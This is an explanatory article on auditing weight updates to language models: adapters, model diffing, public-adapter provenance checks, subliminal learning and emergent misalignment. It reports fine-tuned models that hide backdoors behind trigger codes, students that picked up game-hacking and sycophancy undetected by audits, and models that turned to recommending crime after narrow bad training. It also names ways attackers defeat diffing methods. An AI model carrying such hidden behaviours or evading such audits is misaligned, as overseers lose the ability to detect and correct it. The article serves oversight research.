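# What a Separable Weight Update Lets Overseers Know: Location, Origin and Effect

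## Three things to know about a weight update

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights or parameters, and large models have billions of them. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) gives the example of a straight line, y = mx + b, where the parameters are the slope m and the intercept b, which determine where the line runs. A language model turns an input text into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by tables of weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one text to the next, while the weights stay the same.

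Developers fit a model's weights in stages. Pre-training uses a very large general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, more specific set, for instance so that the model follows instructions or handles legal documents. Developers can fine-tune again after release, which is a problem for anyone relying on earlier checks. The documents about a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) include a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, and perhaps an outside party's sign-off. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each of these documents refers to one exact set of weights, and treats the loss of that certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of continued learning. After an update, an overseer (a developer's safety staff, an outside auditor, or a company that downloaded the model) has to work out how much of the old evidence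 still applies. The model before the update is called the base model.

How hard this is depends partly on how the developer stores the change. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a dense update, which overwrites all or most of the weights with slightly different values and produces a new model of the same size.

An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged. The developer trains a small set of extra weights beside them, and the model adds the adapter's output to its own.

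Some models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each piece of input. A developer can train one expert on the new material and freeze the rest. Other models contain a large table of key-value pairs, called memory slots. The model reads a slot only when its key matches the current activation, so a developer can write new knowledge into a few slots and leave the rest unchanged. Adapters, experts and memory slots all allow separable updates, meaning the change sits in its own parameters and an operator can list it, switch it off or remove it.

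### Location, origin and effect

An overseer can ask where a weight update is, which data and trainer produced it, and what it makes the model do. Overseers can easily mistake knowing an update's location for knowing its effect, because a change in a small, labelled file feels like one that someone understands.

Location is a question about storage. For a separable update the answer is a list of parameters.

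Overseers have to learn the origin, or provenance, of a weight update from records, because the weights themselves don't identify who made them. These records are often poor. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning datasets are frequently unpublished or too large to work with. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) found adapters on public hubs that did not match the version of the base model they were meant for, and others that contained almost no change. Comparing the models does not make up for missing records. *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one such comparison method and concedes that it cannot establish where a difference came from. A developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or it may have emerged unintended from the data.

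The effect of a weight update has three parts: the behaviour itself, the conditions under which it appears, and whatever else changed along the way. An overseer can know one without the others. For example, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to work references to the NBA into its answers if and only if the user's message opens with a "SEP code" that starts with 432. When asked whether language models are smart, the model compares them to star basketball players if the code is right, and answers like any other assistant if the code is wrong or missing. The code is a trigger, an input pattern without which a trained behaviour stays hidden. Someone could learn that this model brings up basketball and never find the code, or notice that the code matters and not know why.

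Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues measured side effects in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on eight tasks such as recognising cars and traffic signs. In the smallest version of CLIP, average accuracy on those tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition outside the training, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. In the largest version, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.6%. A trainer who had measured only the eight tasks would have missed these losses. Checking for side effects also has no natural end, because an update might change anything the model can do.

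### An update small enough to work by hand

The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ of the base model and replace it in the computation with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are the new, trainable matrices. A has r rows and one column for each number in the input, while B has r columns and one row for each number in the output. The rank r is the number of independent directions in the change, and α is a constant that scales the change. Before training, A is random and B is all zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model gives the same outputs as the base model.

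A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an ordinary size, has 16,777,216 entries, and a dense update can change each of them independently. A rank-1 adapter for that matrix has one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, 8,192 in total, or 1/2,048 as many. At rank 16 the count is 131,072, still under 1%. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough even where the full rank is 12,288. A rank-1 update may still change all 16,777,216 entries, but 8,192 numbers determine all of those changes.

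In a two-by-two example with a rank-1 update and α = 1, A is the row a = (1, 0), B is the column b = (0, 2), and the input is x = (3, 5). The adapter first multiplies a by x, which gives 1×3 + 0×5 = 3. It then multiplies b by 3 to get (0, 6) and adds this to the base matrix's output. If the base matrix passes its input through unchanged, the update changes the output from (3, 5) to (3, 11). For any input (x₁, x₂), the update adds (0, 2x₁). The row a determines how strongly the update responds to an input, and the column b determines what it adds.

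An overseer who has a and b therefore knows all the arithmetic of the update, but its effect on the model's behaviour also depends on what the base model uses the second coordinate for. Suppose the next layer contains a unit that switches on when the second coordinate exceeds 10. The update switches the unit on for the input (3, 5), but for (1, 5) it raises the second coordinate only from 5 to 7, so the unit stays off. The effect depends on the threshold of 10, which is in the base model and not in a or b. If no later layer uses the second coordinate, the update doesn't change the model's behaviour.

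In real models, though, a coordinate rarely stands for just one thing. The running list of activations that passes from layer to layer has "no built-in basis" (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). Each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and later layers can rotate, amplify and mix it.

One possible remedy is a dictionary of features, which are directions in the activations that stand for something a person can name. Such dictionaries exist for some base models. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested one set of them on Google's Gemma-2-9B by training four adapters, of ranks 4 to 32, and trying to rebuild each adapter's changes to the activations from the base model's dictionary. At every layer and rank examined, the error was 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the change itself. Dictionaries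 trained on the changes cut the error by 46% to 86%. This is one preprint by an independent researcher, on one model and one training set. The base model's dictionaries were also trained on whole activations, not on differences between activations, so some of the error may come only from giving them an unfamiliar kind of input. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a dictionary that describes the base model well will also cover what an adapter adds.

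### What subtraction recovers, and what separate storage adds

Even when a dense update wasn't stored separately, it can be isolated by subtracting the base model's weights, if someone kept the earlier checkpoint. Ilharco and colleagues subtract the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned weights and call the result a task vector. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) does the same for each matrix. Multiplying a matrix's weight difference by any activation gives the change in that matrix's output for that activation. This is the same calculation as in the worked example, with a fuller matrix.

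Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, rewrites any matrix, including this difference of 16.8 million numbers, as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by size. Zhong and Raghunathan kept the twenty largest pieces for each of two matrices per layer and looked for activations that aligned unusually well with them. They tested this on nine setups in which a secret trigger disabled the model's safety training, some of them dense fine-tunes. The method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered responses, with false alarms below 1%.

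Adapters can lose their separateness just as easily. Hu and colleagues recommend merging the adapter into the base weights for use, because a single matrix runs faster. Anyone who holds A and B can subtract their product to recover W₀, but everyone else has only the merged matrix. *Safe-CLIP* (2023), which describes an image-and-text model fine-tuned to remove unsafe content, notes that a third party with the merged model would have no easy access to the original weights. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that reversibility is a property of the adaptation method itself, because an operator can unload separate parameters exactly, while no procedure guarantees recovery of the original shared weights without a saved snapshot. With that snapshot, a dense update is exactly reversible too, so much of the difference depends on which files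 someone kept.

Separate storage still has three advantages over saving every checkpoint. The most important is attribution across a series of updates. If a single weight goes from 0.50 to 0.53 in one dense update and to 0.49 in the next, an overseer with only the first and last checkpoints sees a change of −0.01 and can't recover either step. Saving every checkpoint avoids this but takes far more storage. Hu and colleagues report that a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes, while a rank-4 adapter for it takes 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions therefore need about 35 terabytes as full copies, or about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus a hundred adapters. Adapters in their own files stay attributable however many are added later. Their effects may not stay as separate, because an adapter trained while an earlier one was active can come to depend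 on it, and removing the earlier one then leaves an untested combination.

A separable update also leaves fewer numbers to search, and researchers have gone through the components of rank-1 adapters one at a time. It also makes an on/off test easy, because an operator can run the same prompt with and without the update and compare the answers without loading a second full model. For experts and memory slots, the operator also has to check whether the model selected them. The test covers only the prompts someone tries. The basketball model, for example, would behave the same with and without its update on a thousand prompts that lacked the right code.

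### Comparing the model before and after

Model diffing means finding and describing how two models differ, usually a base model and its updated version. Anthropic explains that the name comes from the tool programmers use to list the changed lines of a program, so that a reviewer reads fifty lines instead of a million. The analogy holds for finding a change but not for reading it, because a changed weight, unlike a changed line of code, has no meaning that can be read directly. Researchers can subtract one model's weights from the other's. They can also run both models on the same text and subtract the activations, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference on the first few tokens of random text often carries a signal of what the fine-tuning was for. A third method uses only the outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West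 and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' next-token scores on ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often, on the reasoning that a model trained on documents about baking cakes may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. With all three methods, it is hard to show that a feature found in the updated model comes from the fine-tuning at all, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

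Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the weight, activation and output methods on copies of Qwen3.5-4B with planted backdoors (hidden behaviours behind a trigger). They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour. Their best weight-based method placed such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The activation and output methods lost most of the signal when the trainer penalised the model for departing from the base model on clean text. The weight-based methods lost it when the attacker reordered a layer's hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes subtraction compare the wrong entries of the two matrices. The scoring also requires knowing the target word in advance, which a real auditor would not.

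Their controls matter more for the question of effect. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods, built to find the trigger, ranked it just as high in a control model that had no backdoor. The method had found what fine-tuning taught the model to detect, so an auditor would still have had to test whether the trigger activated a backdoor.

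## Checking the origin of public adapters

Comparing an updated model with its base requires having the right base. A company that trains its own adapters knows which model it used, but someone who downloads an adapter from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one, has to rely on what the publisher says. The publisher usually names the base model both on a web page for people and in a configuration file for software, and the two can disagree.

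Aharon and colleagues studied forgetting by asking how much ability a model loses when an operator merges several public adapters into it one after another. They found that a defective adapter was causing much of the loss, and they now propose two checks that an adapter should pass before anyone merges it.

### Two checks on a downloaded adapter

First, the base model named in the adapter's configuration file must exactly match the name of the operator's model. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct count as different models, but they share an architecture, so software can load an adapter for one into the other without an error. Requiring an exact match would also reject an adapter that lists the same weights under another address, so an auditor needs a list of equivalent names.

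The second check measures the size of the change:

‖Δ‖ = √( Σ_ℓ ‖s · B_ℓ A_ℓ‖² )

Here ℓ runs over the matrices that the adapter changes, and s is the adapter's scaling constant, usually α/r. The inner bars are the Frobenius norm, which squares every entry, adds the squares and takes the square root. The whole expression is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, and it must exceed 1.0. In the two-by-two example above, the entries of BA are 0, 0, 2 and 0, so its norm is 2 and it passes. Aharon and colleagues measure the product rather than A and B separately because someone could double every number in A and halve every number in B without changing the update.

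They applied both checks to six adapters listed on the hub for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran each adapter on ten short prompts and measured the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities moved (zero means no change).

| Adapter | Norm | KL divergence on ten prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 16.62 | 0.42 | passes |
| Code | 1.73 | 0.04 | passes |
| Medical | 1.55 | 0.06 | passes |
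| General language | 1.07 | 0.01 | passes |
| Second "code" adapter | 0.02 | 0.00 | fails on size |
| Llama-3 adapter listed for Llama-3.1 | 46.1 | 0.10 | fails on base model |

The threshold of 1.0 is a convention that fits this group. Any value from 0.1 to 1.07 would give the same verdicts. Aharon and colleagues put the upper limit at 1.5, but their general-language adapter would fail at that value.

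### How common the failures are

To estimate how often public adapters fail, the researchers searched the hub for adapters for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and randomly sampled 40 from each set of results. Of these 80 adapters, 62 loaded and six (7.5%) passed both checks, all of them for Llama. Among the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 contained almost no change.

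The paper's introduction describes the 7.5% as the share of adapters that pass "for their declared base", but the appendix makes clear that the researchers compared each adapter with the base model they had chosen themselves. An adapter for version 0.2 of the Mistral model counts as a failure even if its publisher labelled it correctly and it works well on version 0.2. That accounts for most of the Mistral results, where 26 of the 27 adapters that loaded named another base. So the figure estimates how often a hurried user who picks a search result gets an adapter that fits one particular model, and doesn't measure how many adapters have false labels. The count of near-empty adapters doesn't have this problem, because an adapter's norm doesn't depend on the choice of base model.

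### How one adapter changed the maths score

The near-empty "code" adapter moved no test score by more than half a point and never changed the model's most likely next token on the ten prompts. An operator who merged it with three others would believe they had tested four adapters when they had effectively tested three.

The other defective adapter was harmful. Its hub page described it as compatible with Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3. Aharon and colleagues measured its effect on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths word problems, of which the unmodified Llama-3.1 model solved 70.7%. Merging the four sound adapters lowered this to 61.5%, a loss of 9.2 points. When they replaced the sound code and medical adapters with the two defective ones, the loss grew to 21.7 points.

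That swap changed two files at once, so the researchers couldn't tell which one was responsible. In further runs they kept all four sound adapters and added the defective ones one at a time. The near-empty adapter lowered the score by another 0.3 points. The Llama-3 adapter lowered it to 38.1%, 23.4 points below the four sound adapters alone. Almost all of the extra damage came from the Llama-3 adapter, and the amount depended on which other adapters were merged with it. Researchers who included this file in a study of forgetting would have blamed the merging method for the damage.

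Aharon and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch, arguing that the adapter's changes fit the weights of Llama-3 but act like noise in Llama-3.1. This is plausible, but the runs only show that this particular file caused the damage. They don't include the adapter on Llama-3, where it might also have hurt maths performance. The adapter is nearly three times as large as the largest sound adapter, and some adapters with the correct base also lowered GSM8K scores. On Mistral, one of them lowered the score by 13.3 points by itself.

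The ten-prompt test missed the problem. The Llama-3 adapter changed the model's output less than the sound maths adapter did, and its effect was plausible by the researchers' rule of thumb. The problem was immediately clear from the line in the configuration file. A record of origin can thus catch a problem that a quick test of behaviour misses, although the full maths test would have caught this one too.

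### What can pass both checks

Aharon and colleagues call their checks necessary but not sufficient. An adapter can pass and still be too weak to be useful, or it can have a large norm and contain a backdoor or a jailbreak (a change that gets the model to ignore its safety training). The norm measures only the size of an update, because squaring the changes discards their signs and adding them up discards their positions. In the two-by-two example, b = (0, 2) raises the second coordinate, (0, −2) lowers it and (2, 0) raises the first, but all three updates have a norm of 2.

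The name check is no better against a malicious publisher, who can train a harmful adapter on the correct base model and declare that base truthfully. For cases where the metadata might be wrong, the researchers add a cryptographic fingerprint of the base model's files. An operator can use it to confirm that their copy of the base matches the fingerprinted one, but not to determine which model the publisher trained the adapter on.

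Even the four sound adapters didn't do what their labels suggested. The maths adapter raised the score on a harder maths test by one point, within the margin of error, and lowered GSM8K by 4.7. The researchers searched for the best weighting of the four adapters on 200 practice problems and got the highest maths score by subtracting half of the maths adapter. Merging all four at full strength cut the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 62.8% to 44.5%. Halving every adapter's change brought GSM8K back to 70.5% but HumanEval only to 56.1%. All four had clean records, so the checks didn't reveal these problems.

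### Searching for what a publisher left out

If the publisher may be hiding something, the overseer has to examine the adapter's content. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. A small adapter can teach such a model to draw a particular person, a copyrighted character or sexual content. Sharing sites mostly moderate these adapters by reading the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures. Qiu and colleagues cite a study that flagged 33,804 of 221,304 uploads to one such site, CivitAI, as targeting real individuals.

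Their moderator has the adapter and the base model it belongs to, but no training images, no trigger words and no list of concepts to try. The task is to find a prompt that makes the adapter draw what its creator trained it to draw. A good prompt has to satisfy three conditions:

- The images it produces with the adapter resemble one another.
- They differ clearly from what the base model draws for the same prompt.
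- The prompt lines up with the input directions to which the adapter responds most strongly.

The third condition makes the search practical because software can calculate it without generating images. Singular value decomposition gives each update a set of input directions v and strengths σ, and the squared size of the update's response to an input z is the sum of σ²(v·z)² over the directions. The two-by-two example has one direction, (1, 0), with strength 2. The input (3, 5) gives 4 × 9 = 36, the square of the 6 that the update added, while (0, 5) gives zero. In an image model, the prompt's representation feeds directly into some of the matrices that adapters change, so a program can score many prompts this way.

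The method, SCOPE, first searches for prompts with high alignment and keeps a shortlist. It then generates images for the shortlist with and without the adapter, discards prompts whose images vary more with the adapter than without it, and ranks the rest by how distinctive their images are and how much different prompts agree. To test the method, Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark of varied concepts and scored each prompt by how closely its images matched reference pictures of the true concept, which are not available to a moderator.

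Qiu and colleagues' search gives an overseer part of the adapter's effect, a behaviour and a prompt that brings it out, along with a hint about the training images. It doesn't identify who trained the adapter. It also relies on the assumption that the creator's main subject leaves the strongest trace in the adapter's leading directions. Because the search looks only for that dominant concept, it might miss a few pictures of a real person added to a training set made up mostly of a harmless art style. A moderator also needs the compatible base model to run the search, so the first of Aharon and colleagues' checks is needed here too. For language models, researchers have tried to recover a written skill from an adapter and to find the hidden behaviours in a set of 56 test models.

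### What a record of a modular update contains

People often argue that weight updates should be stored separately because this makes them easier to audit and roll back. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) make a careful version of this argument in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. They list 48 ways to change a trained model and describe each by six properties: what changes, the goal, the data it needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it touches, and the type of model. They call a separable update that leaves the base model unchanged "modular".

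One example is a hospital's change log, which records that someone "fine-tuned" a medical model on recent hospital data and added new clinical guidelines. An auditor can't tell from this whether the base weights changed. A clearer entry lists an adapter on a frozen base model separately from an update to the documents the system searches. A reviewer then knows which two parts to inspect and which to remove if something goes wrong.

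That answers the question of location well but gives much less information about origin. The data property would record the hospital's training set as "small labeled", meaning tens to hundreds of annotated examples, and the model property would record the base as a large language model. An adapter for Llama-3 loaded into Llama-3.1 would get the same six entries as a correctly matched one, because the six properties include neither the exact base version nor the person who trained the adapter. An organisation could add both to its records, and Aharon and colleagues' results are a strong reason to.

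The record gives only the intended effect of a change. It would label the maths adapter that lowered the GSM8K score "task specialization". Afdideh and colleagues warn that their scheme neither proves that an operator made the change as described nor replaces end-to-end validation. Their modular category also stops applying once someone merges the adapters. They class the result as a "fused composition", whose behaviour nobody can attribute to any single parent.

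Rolling back is still valuable, because an operator can remove a part without understanding it. But someone first has to notice that the behaviour has gone wrong, which takes testing.

The legal test in Europe also depends on a change's effect. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". According to *Update Opacity* (2026), a change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and wasn't foreseen in the original assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider fixed and documented in advance don't count. Under either test, a change that breaks compliance isn't exempt just because it is stored in a separate file.

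### The same file with a different model

*In-Cell Learning* shows how little overseers can learn about a model's behaviour from an unchanged file. The method exploits quantisation, the rounding of weights to save space. A 4-bit release stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. The range of original values that round to the same code is the weight's cell. If, for simplicity, the levels are 0.1 apart, a stored 0.3 stands for any value between 0.25 and 0.35. If an update moves that weight to 0.34, it still rounds to 0.3.

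The training method makes sure that no weight leaves its cell:

W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s · BAᵀ)

Ŵ holds the released weights, and M holds the distance from each weight to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a small safety margin. A and B are the trainable matrices, s is a fixed constant, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, no weight can move further than its entry in M.

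The paper proves that if every weight stays in its cell, rounding the updated weights with the original scales gives back exactly the original codes. The original scales are essential because rerunning the quantiser would recompute them from the largest weight in each block, which could change the code of a weight that nobody touched. The proof also needs a number format precise enough to keep each weight inside its cell, so the researchers check every weight, up to 24 billion in the largest model. They report two failures, of one weight each, during long series of updates.

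The proof leaves the released codes and scales unchanged. Unlike with an ordinary merged adapter, anyone who has the merged weights and the original scales can recover the certified release exactly. An operator can also withdraw the update by deleting its file. For a model with 27 billion weights, that file is 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 12.2 gigabytes for the codes. However, an overseer can't review the update as a short list of components. In one test, the tanh step turned a product of rank 16 into a weight difference of rank 512, the maximum for that matrix.

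None of this limits what the updated model does. For example, two stored weights of 0.3 and 0.5 that each receive an input of 10 produce a combined output of 8.0. If an update moves them to 0.34 and 0.54, the output rises to 8.8, and a later unit that switches on above 8.5 now fires, although both codes are the same as before. The method is meant to produce such changes. Updated models answered 78% to 88% of the questions in a set about obscure facts that the released model couldn't answer. The researchers state that the model in use is a different function from the released one, and they don't claim that the release's validation carries over.

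Their measurements support that caution. In a series of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 8.2 points after the first update, although the weights still rounded back to the released codes. In another case, the researchers moved every weight back into its cell after training had already gone badly wrong. The resulting model would have passed the check on its codes, but its perplexity was about 2.1 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. A working 4-bit release in the same paper scored 11.3 on one set of texts and 28.5 on another.

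The researchers also tried to turn the limit on weight changes into a limit on behaviour. They used the size of the cells and an approximate measure of how sensitive the output is to each weight to estimate how far the model's output probabilities would drift. The actual drift was about 16 times the estimate for random changes that used an eighth of the available room, and 383 times the estimate for changes that used all of it. They therefore measure the drift directly instead.

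## When the training data are known and the effect is not

Better records would have prevented only some of the trouble with public adapters. The maths adapter that lowered the GSM8K score was well documented. An overseer can have the right base model and read every training example and still not know how the update changed the model's behaviour.

### Number lists that pass on a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats, think about them all the time and let this show in its answers. They then asked it only to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any reply that contained anything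 other than numbers and separators, and collected 10,000 valid examples. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the instruction about cats, then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

When the animal was the wolf, the untrained model named it in 8.9% of its answers and a student with a rank-32 adapter did so in 50.4%. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 lists per teacher and a model that handles both text and images. When asked which animal they love, the original model named a cat 8% of the time and the students did so 42% of the time.

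Someone could read every one of these lists and find no mention of cats. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggest that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher that favours owls would then write certain numbers slightly more often than usual, and a student that learned to do the same would also come to favour owls. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal is in such frequencies by replacing every number with one drawn at random according to the teacher's overall frequencies. In small Pythia models (an open research family), 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, but in another family, OLMo, only 5% to 36% did. An auditor who looked for unusual number counts might therefore catch some of these datasets and miss others.

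Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which Madl (2026) summarises in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but never away.

A model with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student have the same w₁, but the teacher's w₂ is 2 higher, and w₂ matters mainly for questions about animals. For a number prompt with x = (1, 0.5), the teacher's output is 2 × 0.5 = 1 higher than the student's. A training step that reduces this error changes each weight in proportion to its input, so a step size of 0.1 changes the student's weights by (0.1, 0.05). This brings the student's w₂ closer to the teacher's, although nobody trained the student on animals. For a prompt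 with x = (1, 0), the two outputs are equal, so the student's weights don't change.

This result gives the direction of one small step but not how much of a trait transfers. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the cat-loving teacher has the base model's weights and differs only in its instructions. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts much like a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction from the numbers.

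Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was much weaker than between models built from the same base. They counted how often a student's probability of naming the target animal exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were built from the same Pythia model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. It happened in 19% of runs when the pair had different starting weights and a different order of pre-training data, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Using a different base model therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it. However, when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of from written numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

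### What overseers would have predicted

Even an overseer who knew the teacher's hidden instruction could have predicted the wrong effect. Amjith and colleagues told a teacher to hate cats and trained students on numbers it generated. Those students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of the cat-loving teacher. They had picked up the topic but mostly not the attitude, though the attitude made a large difference when the topic was the colour crimson. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

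The transferred behaviour can be more harmful than a preference for a particular animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers attempted to hack in 58.3% of episodes of a game, a tendency they picked up from their teacher.

Subliminal learning also complicates the on/off test. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student with a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of every conversation) that introduced the model as ChatGPT. At test time, the student named a wolf in 97.9% of answers with the same prompt, 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt and 13.0% with no prompt. The training prompt had become an unintended trigger, so an overseer who switched this adapter on and off under Qwen's default prompt would have seen nothing suspicious.

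### Reading the preference from the stored adapter

Amjith and colleagues recovered the hidden preference from the student's weight changes alone. For each candidate word they computed a direction τ, the difference between the base model's activations for that word and its average activations for the other candidates. They then scored the word by how strongly the adapter can write along that direction:

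s(word) = Σ ‖τᵀΔW‖²

The sum is over the matrices in each layer that write to the model's running list of activations, and ΔW is the adapter's change to each matrix. The two-by-two adapter from earlier adds 2 to the second coordinate for each unit of the first, so it gives a score of 4 to a word along (0, 1) and 0 to a word along (1, 0).

They ranked 12,688 English words this way for each of 30 students with preferences for animals or colours. The true preference came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Five of the other six students preferred cats, and for them "kitten" came first. Among 30 possible answers, the method put the right one first for 25 students, while asking the model and comparing the answers' probabilities did so for at most 17.

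This is the best evidence in any of these cases that the update itself can reveal an unexpected effect. However, some word always ranks first, even for an adapter with no hidden preference, so the researchers needed ten clean students as a reference. With that reference, they perfectly separated adapters with a hidden preference from those without one over the English words. They tested only simple concepts that a word or short phrase can name, mostly on one model. A tendency to hack in games would be harder to find in a word list.

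The method also doesn't require the update to be stored separately, because anyone with the base weights can get ΔW by subtraction. Dense updates can also carry subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia by fine-tuning all the weights, although Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they did the same. Nobody has shown that the word ranking works on such a dense update. At rank 256, the ranking placed the preference in the top ten for 10 of 12 students, so it seems to work reasonably well on larger updates.

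Other hidden traits escape every available check. Madl transferred sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, from a teacher model to a student after excluding words that signal agreement or correction from the training objective. The student acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect, and four audits missed the trait in two model families. Madl concludes that for behaviours like this the useful safeguard is control over who trained the teacher and how, because no check of the finished model is reliable.

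### Narrow bad examples, broad bad behaviour

Unlike the data in subliminal learning, which look meaningless, the data in emergent misalignment are visibly flawed, but a reviewer can't see how broadly they will harm the model's behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

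*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the control models did not change in this way, whether they were fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context around the insecure code as well as on the code itself. A scanner that checked only the code for flaws would have treated the harmful dataset and the educational one alike.

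Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, produced slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

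For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained each of four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one area, asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

| Base model | Medical data | Legal data | Security data |
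|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Models trained on good answers in the same areas never exceeded 0.4%, or one answer in 240. The same medical dataset produced 21% in one model and 35% in another, so even someone who knew from experience that the data were dangerous would have had to test each model. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, so some of the gap could be chance.

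### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to what GPT-4o had learned before fine-tuning. They built a dictionary of 2.1 million features from its activations on pre-training text and measured which features became more active after training on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 most promising features, adding its direction to the activations and grading the answers. A feature they call a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It ranked tenth by increase in activation, so a reviewer who looked at only the few largest increases could have missed it.

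On this account, the bad examples increased the activity of a character the model had already learned, and that character also has views on money and politics. An overseer can't see this in the training data, because the character comes from the base model. The two-by-two update posed the same problem, because its effect depended on a threshold in a later layer.

Vetter and colleagues' experiments on open models support this. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature raised the misalignment rate to 62%, higher than in any of their fine-tuning runs. Steering with features picked at random from the same list of changed features almost never had an effect. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned,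 but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Similar subject matter had different effects depending on its form, which is another reason why an overseer learns little from a description of a dataset by topic.

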